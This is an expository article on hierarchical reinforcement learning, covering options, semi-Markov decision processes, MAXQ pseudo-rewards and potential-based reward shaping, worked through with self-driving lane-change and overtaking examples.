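# Reward conflicts between levels in hierarchical reinforcement learning, and the options framework for driving

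## Options, subgoals and two-level control of a car

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the decisions between levels. In a self-driving car, an upper level might pick a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and a lower level would turn it into steering and acceleration. The upper level then has a shorter chain of decisions to learn from, and a manoeuvre learned once can be reused on many trips. However, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, that hierarchical methods typically give up some performance to learn from less data. Designers must also decide which reward each level should learn from, a question that does not arise with a single controller. If the rewards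 differ, each level can do well by its own measure while the car drives badly.

### The decision problem

A car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, behind a slow truck, with the left lane free. Ten times a second, a controller reads the *state*, which consists of the car's speed and position and the distances and speeds of the vehicles around it. It then picks an *action*, in this case a small change in steering and acceleration. Each action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the speed its passengers want, minus a penalty for discomfort. This gives 0.8 per step behind the truck and 1.0 in an open lane. If the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

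A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy that picks steering and acceleration directly, with no levels, is a flat policy. What the controller tries to make large is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.6 of the same reward now. The *value* of a state is the return that a policy can expect from there. Staying behind the truck for good has a value of 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80, and an open lane has a value of 100. Under the best policy, the value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest (a Bellman equation). Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state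 s. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken a little towards the reward received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state.

The reward in this example, speed less discomfort, defines success on the whole trip. That makes it the task reward.

### A lane change as an option

At ten decisions a second, a flat policy has to discover a lane change as a run of some 50 steering commands that fit together, and random trial seldom produces one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, supplied what is now the usual way of treating such a run as a single choice. They called it an option, and defined it by three things: an initiation set, which contains the states where the option may start; a policy, which picks actions while the option runs; and a termination condition, which gives the probability β(s) that the option stops on reaching state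 s. For the car, "change left" could look like this:

- Initiation set: every state in which a lane exists to the left, the gap there is long enough and the car is moving faster than a crawl.
- Policy: steer smoothly towards the centre of the left lane and hold the present speed.
- Termination condition: stop with probability 1 at the centre of the left lane, or as soon as the gap becomes unsafe, and with probability 0 elsewhere.

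*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) describes a lane-change option with much the same form for a simulated three-lane highway. The option takes about five seconds.

A single steering command also fits the definition, as an option that always stops after one step, so an upper level can mix manoeuvres with single actions. An option with a time limit of 50 steps is harder to fit, because when it stops depends on how long it has run, and the state of the road doesn't include that. Sutton and colleagues allow such cases and call them semi-Markov options. To avoid tracking time, a designer can instead let the option stop with probability 1/50 at each step, which, as Klissarov and colleagues note, gives the same expected duration.

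A higher-level policy chooses among the options, which changes the car's observable behavior. For example, two cars may straddle the same lane marking at the same speed, but one is leaving the lane while the other is returning to it, because they are partway through different options.

### One decision above, fifty steps below

The upper level's choices take different lengths of time. A lane change lasts 50 steps, a change of speed perhaps 15, and keeping the lane for a moment just one. A decision problem whose actions vary in length like this is a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues prove that, for any Markov decision process and fixed set of options, choosing among the options and running each to its end is a semi-Markov decision process. This holds because the starting state, the option's policy and termination condition, and the behaviour of the road determine the probabilities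 of where the option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect, regardless of what happened before the choice.

The Bellman equation for the value of option o in state s then becomes

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

where E stands for the expected value, k is the number of steps that the option lasts, s′ is the state in which it stops, and the maximum runs over the options o′ that may start there. The new element is γᵏ, which discounts the future by the time that has really passed.

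In this example, the car receives a reward of 0.8 a step behind the truck. A lane change takes one decision by the upper level and 50 by the lower level, one per step. Reduced comfort lowers the reward to 0.7 a step during the change, but the car then receives 1.0 a step on the open lane. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards during the change add up to 0.7 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 27.65, and those afterwards add 0.99⁵⁰ × 100 = 60.50. The option's value is therefore 88.15, compared with 80 for staying behind the truck for good. Waiting one step before changing lanes gives 0.8 + 0.99 × 88.15 = 88.07, so the upper level should start the change now.

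Treating the lane change as a single step would replace 0.99⁵⁰ with 0.99 and give a value of 126.65. This is clearly wrong, because no state on this road can be worth more than 100. With less tidy numbers, the error would be harder to notice but would still bias the upper level towards long manoeuvres.

The lane change earns 27.65 over its 50 steps, while staying behind the truck for the same 50 steps earns 31.60. The whole benefit of the manoeuvre comes after it has ended, so a lower level whose reward stops at the end of the manoeuvre receives none of that benefit.

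Options can greatly speed up planning. Sutton and colleagues tested them in a small grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. When the goal was a hallway, two sweeps were enough to find an optimal policy, because values spread room by room instead of cell by cell. When the goal was inside a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never completely solve the task, so the planner also needed single-step moves. A fixed set of options limits what the upper level can achieve. A policy has *hierarchical optimality* if it is the best possible within that limit. *Recursive optimality* requires only that each subtask's policy be the best for that subtask, given the policies below it.

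### Learning from whole options and from single steps

The upper level can learn its values by waiting for each option to finish. Write R for the discounted reward collected along the way and α for a small step size. Option-to-option learning then applies the update

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[ R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

once per option. Five seconds of changing lanes yield one correction.

Intra-option learning looks inside. After every single step with reward r it applies

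Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[ r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

where U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′). In words, the value of arriving in s′ is the value of carrying on if the option continues, and the value of the best new choice if it stops, weighted by the chance of each. Both rules aim at the same numbers. One step into the lane change, with 49 to go, carrying on is worth 88.33, and 0.7 + 0.99 × 88.33 gives back 88.15. But the same five seconds now yield 50 corrections. They can also inform other options, since the update is valid for any option that would have taken the same action in that state. In the four-room grid, Sutton and colleagues learned good values for the hallway options from random single steps, without once selecting the options. They proved that the method converges for options with deterministic policies and no dependence on elapsed time, provided that every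 action gets tried in every state without end. An option with a built-in clock falls outside the proof.

Both rules assume that the options do not change. If the lower level is still learning, "change left" may mean an 80-step wobble early in training and a clean 50-step manoeuvre later, so the upper level's older experience no longer describes what the option does. The theorem about semi-Markov decision processes does not cover this problem, called non-stationarity, because it assumes a fixed set of options.

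### Stopping an option early

Running every option to its end simplifies the theory but often produces poor driving. Suppose that two seconds into the lane change a fast car appears in the left lane. Finishing would be worth 92.19 without the fast car, but only 72.19 if cutting in front of it brings an immediate penalty of 20. Steering back takes another two seconds at 0.7 a step and leaves the car behind the truck, free to try again once the fast car has passed. This is worth 84.85, so the upper level should drop the option.

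Sutton and colleagues turned this comparison into a rule that, at each step, interrupts the current option if continuing it is worth less than choosing afresh. They proved that the rule never lowers the value of any state, and that it raises the value of every state from which an interruption can occur. In their example, a route passes through seven landmarks, with one option for reaching each. Running from landmark to landmark took 600 steps. With interruption, the path cut the corners and took 474, compared with 425 for the best possible path. The rule needs little extra computation, since the values it compares are already available from learning or planning. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the guarantee to problems that measure success by long-run reward per step instead of a discounted sum. The upper level can only switch to an option whose initiation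 set contains the present state, so a car halfway across a lane marking needs an option that may start there.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two losses that commitment causes. In a small gridworld with a reward of −1 per step, an upper level that trained and ran with commitment scored −12. Letting the same upper level choose again at every step improved the score to −11, and also training it to choose at every step improved the score to −8. An upper level trained to choose at every step but then held to its commitments scored worst, at −14. The upper level therefore has to be trained the way it will be run. In their four-room experiments, choosing at every step from the start of training worked less well, which fits the idea that commitment helps a learner explore.

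Their guarantee for choosing at every step covers hierarchies of two levels. It can fail in deeper hierarchies because the lower tasks may follow rewards other than the upper task's, so handing control back to the top at every step can reduce the return of the task in question.

Driving systems tend to interrupt options through a safety rule. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) end the upper level's guidance after a violation such as a collision, after a maximum number of steps, or when the estimated risk, which was acceptable when the guidance was chosen, rises above a threshold.

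### Subgoals, managers and workers

Instead of choosing from a list of manoeuvres, the upper level can set a subgoal, such as "the centre of the left lane at 30 metres per second", and leave a lower level to learn how to reach it. The idea goes back to feudal reinforcement learning (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), in which managers set subgoals and reward workers for reaching them. The lower level is usually a single policy that takes the subgoal as an extra input, so it can pursue many different subgoals. The upper level's calculation is the same as before. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) gives it as the reward collected while the lower level pursued the subgoal, plus γ^k times the value of the state at the end, where k is the number of steps taken.

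Many designs fix the number of steps between subgoals. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons: fixed lengths keep the discounting between the levels simple, and they rule out degenerate solutions. Murphy explains that an agent left to learn for itself when a goal is finished may fall into such a solution by declaring every goal done after one step, or by never declaring one done.

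The larger difference from a plain option is the reward. By definition, an option needs no reward of its own, but a worker needs a subtask reward to learn from, and this may differ from the task reward. In the simplest feudal form, given in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), the worker receives 1 when the state equals the subgoal and 0 otherwise.

If the car's lower level receives that reward, a gentle lane change that reaches the subgoal on the fiftieth step earns a discounted reward of 0.61. A swerve that reaches it on the thirtieth step earns 0.75, so the lower level learns to swerve. If the swerve's effect on the passengers cuts the task reward to 0.3 a step while it lasts, the task return falls from 88.15 to 81.78. This is an inter-level conflict, in which improving one level's own reward lowers the other level's reward or, as here, the task reward. The lower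 level has still learned correctly, because it has found the best policy for the reward that the designer gave it.

A lower level that counts reward only up to its goal can also fail to account for what comes next. Murphy considers two actions that complete a goal with the same immediate reward, where one leaves the agent close to many valuable goals and the other leaves it stuck. Such a lower level would value both equally. On the road, it would assign the same value to arriving in the left lane with clear road ahead as to arriving there behind a second truck. Murphy proposes crediting the lower level, at the end of the goal, with the upper level's value for the state it has reached.

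In 1999, Sutton and colleagues had already allowed an option to learn from the task rewards along the way plus a terminal value for the state in which it stops. Depending on its size, the terminal value can remove the conflict or create a new one. If it is 100 for the left lane, the lower level's total for a gentle lane change is 88.15, which equals the lane change's value to the task. If it is below about 86.5, the lower level gets a higher total by staying behind the truck forever, which yields 80, than by changing lanes.

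Dayan and Hinton hid the task reward from the lower levels entirely. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead trains the worker on the task reward plus α times the reward for following the manager's goal, where α is now a weight chosen by the designer. It also allows the worker a smaller discount factor, so that the worker puts more weight on near-term reward than the manager does. But different discount factors can lead two levels with the same reward to opposite choices about whether to overtake. With the task reward alone and γ = 0.9 in place of 0.99, the lane change is worth 7.02 and staying behind the truck 8.00.

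### Which reward for which level

A designer can give both levels the same reward. Jin and colleagues come close to this in highway driving. Their lower level learns from the reward that the environment returns at each short step, and their upper level receives the average of those rewards over the period its guidance is in force. If there is a violation, a fixed penalty replaces the average, because averaging would dilute a crash among many uneventful steps. Their upper level discounts once per decision, regardless of how many steps the decision lasts, unlike in the semi-Markov equation above. A shared reward removes the most obvious source of conflict, but the task reward alone gives the lower level no incentive to follow the upper level's guidance. The lower level must also learn from consequences that may arrive long after the manoeuvre is over.

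Separate rewards for the two levels address that difficulty. A reward for reaching the centre of the left lane arrives quickly and is specific to the subtask, so the lower level can learn from it before the upper level performs well. The risk, as the swerving worker shows, is that training will exploit any gap between the subtask reward and the task reward.

The remaining choice is to have a conventional controller carry out the manoeuvres instead of learning the lower level. The options then stay fixed, the semi-Markov theorem applies unchanged, and there is no subtask reward to cause a conflict. It is also possible to leave the upper level unlearned instead. Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, report that Silva and colleagues trained three policies, for following a lane, turning left and turning right, beneath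 a high-level planner.

Jin and colleagues object that rule-based lower levels limit how flexibly the car can respond and may drift from what the upper level intended. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) illustrates the loss of flexibility. Its upper level learns to choose lanes and speed changes, and a separate pilot module drives the trajectory. The pilot needs time to complete a lane change, so the designers removed every scenario that called for one with less than 6.5 seconds to decide, a restriction that changing the upper level's reward could not have lifted.

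## The taxi problem: subtasks that are each optimal and jointly are not

A lower level that stops counting reward when its subtask ends can conflict with the level above, even if both learn from the task reward. Dietterich pointed out this problem in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) while developing MAXQ, a method for learning every level of a hierarchy at once. The problem did not arise in earlier work because each subtask could end in only one state.

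### A taxi on a 5-by-5 grid

Dietterich's running example is a simulated 5-by-5 gridworld with a few walls. A taxi starts on a random square. A passenger waits at one of four coloured squares (red, green, blue and yellow) and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi has six actions: move one square north, south, east or west, pick up, and put down. Every action earns −1, a delivery earns a further +20, and an illegal pickup or putdown earns −10. The episode ends with the delivery, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. There are 500 states: 25 squares for the taxi, five places for the passenger (the coloured squares and the taxi itself) and four destinations.

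The programmer divides the job into four subtasks:

- Root is the whole job. It calls Get and Put.
- Get fetches the passenger. It calls Navigate and the pickup action.
- Put delivers the passenger. It calls Navigate and the putdown action.
- Navigate(t) drives to the coloured square t, using the four moves.

For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, what it may call and, if some end states are better than others, a *pseudo-reward* for each end state. The taxi then learns a policy for the subtask from the task reward it earns while the subtask runs, plus the pseudo-reward. The pseudo-reward applies only where the subtask ends, whereas potential-based shaping can add reward at every step.

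### Splitting a value between levels

Write V(i, s) for the reward that subtask i can expect to collect from state s until it ends. Suppose that i calls a child subtask a, which runs for N steps and stops in state s′. As in the Bellman equation for options, the expected reward then splits in two. The first part is what the child collects over those N steps, which is V(a, s). The second is the expected value of γᴺ V(i, s′), the reward for finishing the parent task afterwards. Dietterich calls this second part the completion function, C(i, s, a). The value of calling a from within i is therefore

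Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

The same split applies to V(a, s), and so on down to single actions, whose value is simply their expected immediate reward.

For example, the taxi is one square south of red, where a passenger wants to go to blue. The trip takes one move, a pickup, seven moves and a putdown, which cost 10 in all, and the delivery earns 20. The state is therefore worth 10, which MAXQ computes from four numbers:

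| Part of the value | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving north | −1 |
| Finishing Navigate(red) after that move | 0 |
| Finishing Get after Navigate(red): the pickup | −1 |
| Finishing Root after Get: 20 − 8 | 12 |
| Total | 10 |

The learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, updates a parent's completion function each time a child ends. For each subtask with pseudo-rewards, it keeps one version of this function that includes them, to guide choices inside the subtask, and another that excludes them, which the parent uses to estimate the child's value. The parent's estimate therefore reflects only the actual rewards.

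All the levels learn at the same time, so the upper levels' learning problem is non-stationary, a case the theorem about fixed options doesn't cover. Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q still converges, because the upper levels' problem stops changing as the lower policies converge. The proof applies to values stored in tables, and it requires the program to keep trying every action while its choices gradually become greedy, and to break ties in a fixed order. Without a fixed order, a child subtask could keep switching between policies that are equally good for the child but leave its parent task in different states.

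### A room with two exits

MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask is optimized for the task reward earned until it ends, plus any pseudo-reward. This policy can earn less total task reward than the hierarchically optimal one, which may require some subtask to do worse on its own objective.

Dietterich shows that subtasks can each be optimal without being jointly optimal. In his example, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room, with a reward of −1 per move. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The subtask Exit ends at either door with a pseudo-reward of zero, so its best policy is to take the nearer door. A robot two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one therefore leaves by the lower door and takes eight moves to reach the goal, when six would be enough.

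Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one fixes this. The policy for Exit then reflects the penalties that follow each door, and the recursively optimal policy becomes the best policy overall.

Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2007), in *Hierarchical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss in a small simulated factory. A vehicle carries parts from two machines, through either of two doors, to two delivery stations. Delivering a part from machine 1 earns 20, delivering one from machine 2 earns 1, and every other action earns −1. The hierarchically optimal policy always serves machine 1. The recursively optimal policy alternates between the machines because the "go to machine" subtask ends on arrival at either one, before the delivery reward. MAXQ-Q learned the alternating policy and delivered parts worth less in total. The algorithms that found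 the better policy learned more slowly because they had more values to estimate.

One of those algorithms uses Andre and Russell's three-part split of the value. Along with V and C, the split has a third term for all the reward received after the current subtask ends.

### An overtake before a motorway exit

A car must pass a truck and then leave the motorway by an exit on the right. The reward is −1 per second, without discounting. The overtake may end in either lane once the truck is behind the car. It takes 8 seconds if it ends in the left lane and 11 if it ends in the right. Getting from the left lane back across to the exit takes another 6 seconds.

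| Overtake ends in | Time inside the overtake | Extra time afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Right lane | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The lower level's reward measures time only until the overtake ends, so the lower level chooses the left lane and the trip takes 3 seconds longer. This is an inter-level conflict even though both levels' rewards measure only time.

The upper level can't fix this by learning better values, because it already learns the correct total penalty for calling the overtake, which is 14. If staying behind the truck has a penalty of 13, the upper level's best decision is not to overtake, even though the hierarchy could represent an overtake with a penalty of 11. The car then stays behind a truck it should have passed, although each level has made the best choice available to it.

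With a pseudo-reward of −p for ending in the left lane, the lower level compares 8 + p with 11. The right lane is better if p is greater than 3, and the lanes tie if p equals 3.

The size of the penalty matters more once traffic varies. Suppose denser traffic in the right lane raises the time for ending there to 13. The right lane is still better for the whole trip, at 13 against 14 for the left, but a penalty of 4 makes the left lane look better, at 12. If the time rises to 15, the left lane becomes the better choice, but a penalty of 10 makes it look worse. A penalty of 6 leads to the correct choice in all of these cases, because it equals the time that the lower level would otherwise leave out.

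Even a penalty of 6 is wrong on a stretch with no exit ahead, where the car can stay in the left lane without losing time. The penalty then makes the car take 11 seconds for an overtake that could take 8. Dietterich suggests giving the upper level a few copies of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards. Here, one copy of the overtake would have the penalty and the other would not. Because the upper level's values exclude pseudo-rewards, it would compare the copies by the time they actually take. The copy with the penalty would take 11 seconds in either case, while the copy without it would take 14 seconds before the exit and 8 elsewhere.

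### Mistakes in defining a subtask

A badly chosen pseudo-reward can be worse than having none. In the journal version of the MAXQ paper, Dietterich places a large penalty just inside the upper door of the two-exit room and assumes the programmer's pseudo-reward still forces the robot to leave that way. The recursively optimal policy then incurs the penalty on every trip. Raising the penalty can make this policy arbitrarily worse than the hierarchically optimal one.

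The rule for when a subtask ends can also cause trouble. If the robot can also move west, and the second room's subtask ends either at the goal or on leaving the room, the robot may shuttle between the rooms forever, since each crossing completes a subtask. In a larger maze of hallways and intersections, Dietterich had to specify that "exit the hallway" meant reaching a different intersection. Otherwise the quickest way to finish was to step back into the intersection the robot had just left. A lane-change subtask that ended at the centre of any lane would have the same flaw, since the car starts at the centre of one.

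In his experiments, Dietterich used a pseudo-reward of 0 for the intended end states and a large fixed penalty, such as −100, for all others. This keeps a subtask from ending in failure when it could succeed. It doesn't help with the overtake, because ending in either lane counts as success.

### Why designers accept recursive optimality

The best way to leave the two-exit room depends on where the goal is. A hierarchically optimal Exit therefore needs the goal's location as an input and has to learn a separate policy for each location. With a pseudo-reward of zero for both doors, Exit needs only the robot's position, and the programmer can reuse it for any goal, although how well it performs will depend on the goal. Similarly, an overtake that ignores the route needs to observe only the nearby lanes and vehicles and works on every motorway, but an overtake that always ends in the correct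 lane for the trip must also observe the distance to the motorway exit.

Leaving out parts of the state in this way is called state abstraction. Dietterich's *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives an everyday example: a person walking from the bedroom to the kitchen doesn't need to think about where the car is. In the taxi problem, Navigate can ignore the passenger, which cuts its table from 8,000 values to 400. Flat Q-learning needs 3,000 values for the whole problem. MAXQ stores separate tables for each subtask, so it needs 14,000 values without state abstraction, but only 632 with it.

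Part of the saving depends on not discounting. After Get, the taxi is always at the passenger's starting square, wherever it came from, so Root needs only 16 values for finishing the job, one for each pair of passenger start and destination. With discounting, these values would also depend on how long Get takes, and therefore on the taxi's starting square. Driving controllers usually discount, so they would lose this part of the saving.

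Shrinking a subtask's state can also make its reward unpredictable. Dietterich considers a taxi with a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. If Navigate's state omits the fuel level, its tables cannot predict when the penalty will occur. Dietterich proposes splitting the task reward by hand, so that single moves keep their −1 and the fuel penalty goes to Root, which chooses when to refuel. Dietterich found such splits easy to make in every problem studied, but left open how a program could find them automatically.

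### MAXQ against flat Q-learning

The main experiment used a "fickle" taxi. Each move goes sideways with probability 0.2, and the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 once the taxi has moved one square from the pickup. Dietterich tuned each method's settings separately and averaged 100 runs.

Every version of MAXQ started better than flat Q-learning, because the hierarchy rules out pointless actions such as trying to put down a passenger while navigating. Without state abstraction, MAXQ took longer to converge than flat Q-learning. With state abstraction, it reached the best performance the hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, and flat Q-learning needed about twice as many to reach the same level.

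Flat Q-learning then went on to reach the true optimum. MAXQ could not, because it runs each subtask to its end, so the taxi keeps driving to the old destination after the passenger has changed it. The conflict in the overtaking example was not the cause, since recursive and hierarchical optimality coincide in this task.

In a navigation task devised by Kaelbling, MAXQ with state abstraction learned about three times as fast as flat Q-learning. In the maze of hallways, it learned about ten times as fast, although there was almost nothing to abstract. It also stored more values there, 52,043 compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning. The hierarchy's constraints on behaviour may explain much of the tenfold gain. But the two methods explored the maze differently, and Dietterich chose MAXQ's starting values carefully, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the hierarchy alone.

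### Choosing again at every step

To handle the fickle passenger, Dietterich has the program learn with the hierarchy but lets it switch subtasks before they finish when acting. At every step, the program searches all the paths from Root down to a single action, adds up the stored values along each, and takes the action at the end of the path with the highest total. This extends the interruption rule for options to hierarchies of any depth. Dietterich proves that, with correct values, the resulting policy is never worse than the hierarchical one.

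The values have to be correct in many more states, though. During ordinary training, the taxi rarely tries a putdown anywhere except at the coloured squares. Its estimates for other squares are therefore poor, so switching to step-by-step choice after training gives bad results. Dietterich made the change gradually. At first the taxi could follow a subtask for up to 500 steps before Root chose again, and this limit fell by 10 with each trial until it reached one step. Performance dipped during the change and then rose to the true optimum. In Kaelbling's task, the same procedure shortened the average route by about one move but left it about one move longer than optimal.

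This would not correct the overtake. Within each subtask, the search still ranks continuations by their reward up to the end of that subtask, so ending the overtake on the left still ranks highest. The upper level could abandon the overtake partway, but only for another subtask on its list, such as one for moving right.

### Learning the pseudo-rewards

A program could also learn the pseudo-rewards. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed guessing them, solving all the subtasks, replacing each guess with the value that the solution gives to the corresponding end state, and repeating. The procedure reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it solves the whole problem again in every round and may be no faster than learning without a hierarchy. Dietterich suggested updating the pseudo-reward each time a subtask ends, using the parent's current value for the state reached. Murphy's later proposal for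 crediting a lower level at the end of its goal follows the same idea.

Cao and Ray, in *Bayesian Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2012), explain why simply updating pseudo-rewards can fail. The ideal pseudo-reward for an end state is the reward that a hierarchically optimal policy would collect from that state until the whole task ends. But changing a pseudo-reward changes how the subtask behaves, which creates a new learning problem. If early estimates favour the left lane, the car keeps ending the subtask there and learns little about the alternative.

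Cao and Ray therefore store a probability distribution for each pseudo-reward instead of a single estimate. When a parent task finishes, the program calculates the reward that followed the end of each child, adds the current estimate of the parent's own pseudo-reward, and updates the child's distribution. It then draws a new pseudo-reward at random from the updated distribution. In the overtaking example, the penalty for ending in the left lane might be 2 in one draw and 7 in another. With a penalty of 7, the car ends in the right lane, and the program observes no further penalty. As evidence builds up, the draws vary less. The program uses only recent observations, because early ones come from policies that are still poor.

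Cao and Ray tested the method on a hallway maze with 4,320 states and on a taxi problem in which the passenger may get out at any coloured square and delivery earns no bonus, so that Navigate needs a pseudo-reward to favour the right square. In both, pseudo-rewards of zero gave worse policies than suitable pseudo-rewards did. Learned pseudo-rewards gave policies as good as hand-set ones did, often in fewer episodes. Simple updating did about as well as a recursively optimal policy in the taxi problem but failed to converge in the maze. An algorithm based on Andre and Russell's three-part split also found good policies, but more slowly. Cao and Ray suggest that this is because it estimates all the later reward, when a subtask needs only enough information to prefer the right end state.

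These results come from two small problems, and Cao and Ray hypothesize but do not prove convergence to a hierarchically optimal policy. Their full method also learns a model of the environment and trains in it, which adds computing time. On the standard fickle taxi, 500 episodes took 205 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for ordinary MAXQ.

Learning the pseudo-rewards also doesn't solve the problem of a subtask seeing too little of the state. Dietterich notes that if a subtask ignores part of the state, its learned pseudo-reward has to be an average over everything it ignores. Suppose the overtake subtask ignores the route, and an exit is coming up on one trip in three. The average penalty for ending in the left lane is then 2 seconds, which is too little to change the choice, so the car ends every overtake there. This is the best fixed choice, at an average of 10 seconds against 11,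 but the car still loses 3 seconds whenever it has to exit.

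## Subtask rewards that stay consistent with the task reward

A pseudo-reward applies only where a subtask ends. Designers often want to guide the lower level along the way too, because a reward that arrives only at the end gives it little to learn from early in training. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to keep its balance and ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, earning the extra reward on part of every lap.

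The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with four positions in a row that lead to a goal. Each move between positions earns −1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, moving back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes this, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

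### Rewarding the change in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this remedy into a general form. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that expresses how promising the state looks. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Potentials can also be based on subgoals. For a gridworld with four flags to collect in order before the goal, Ng and colleagues used the potential −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal.

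The proof that this shaping leaves a flat policy's best choices alone takes one line of algebra. Start from the Bellman equation for Q(s, a), subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the same task with reward r + F. The value of each action under the shaped reward is therefore its old value minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless it only rescales the original reward.

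If Φ equals the true value of each state, every state has a shaped value of zero under the best policy, and the shaped value of an action is its original value minus that of the best action in the same state. For the car behind the truck, changing lanes now was worth 88.15 and waiting one step was worth 88.07. Their shaped values would be 0 and −0.08, and a learner could tell the two actions apart without estimating any distant reward.

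Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose table of values starts at Φ instead of zero. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, and a bad one causes a delay that further training can overcome.

### The sum over a subtask

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards are

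[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in the middle cancels. Over a subtask of d steps, they come to

γᵈΦ(end) − Φ(start)

The lower level's choices don't change where the subtask starts, so Φ(start) cannot affect them. They do change where it ends. If training stops counting reward when the subtask ends, γᵈΦ(end) stays in the total and favours endings with a high potential. On a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero, which is why the flat agent did not have this problem.

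*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the leftover term can make an agent learn to choose the wrong goal. In its example, an agent can move from one state to either goal 1, which earns 0, or goal 2, which earns 100. The designer has given goal 1 a potential of 1,000 and goal 2 a potential of 10. With shaping, goal 1 earns 1,000γ and goal 2 earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent learns to choose goal 1 whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Cancelling the shaping reward on the final move doesn't help, because the potentials of the states just before the two goals could differ just as much. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whichever state an episode stops, even if it stops only because time runs out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

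This rule is right for the end of a whole task. Suppose a simulated car's potential equals the distance it has covered, and a crash ends the episode. Without the rule, a car that crashes after 900 metres keeps credit for those 900 metres.

For the end of a subtask, the same rule can bring back the conflict that the designer wanted to remove. A zero potential at the end restores the subtask's original ranking of policies, and that ranking ignores the rest of the trip. In the lane-change example, suppose the lower level learns from the task reward until the manoeuvre ends, with a potential of 88.15 at the start:

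| Lower level's behaviour | Task reward before the end | Shaped total, Φ(end) = 0 | Shaped total, Φ(end) = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle lane change, 50 steps | 27.65 | −60.50 | 0.00 |
| Swerve, 30 steps | 7.81 | −80.34 | −6.37 |
| Stay behind the truck for good | 80.00 | −8.15 | −8.15 |

If the potential is zero at the end of the subtask, the lower level learns never to change lanes. If it is 100, the value of continuing in the open lane, the lower level learns the gentle lane change, and the totals show exactly how much each alternative loses. This shaping has the same effect on the subtask's best policy as a pseudo-reward of Φ(end). For the overtake before the motorway exit, a potential 6 lower in the left lane could replace the penalty of 6.

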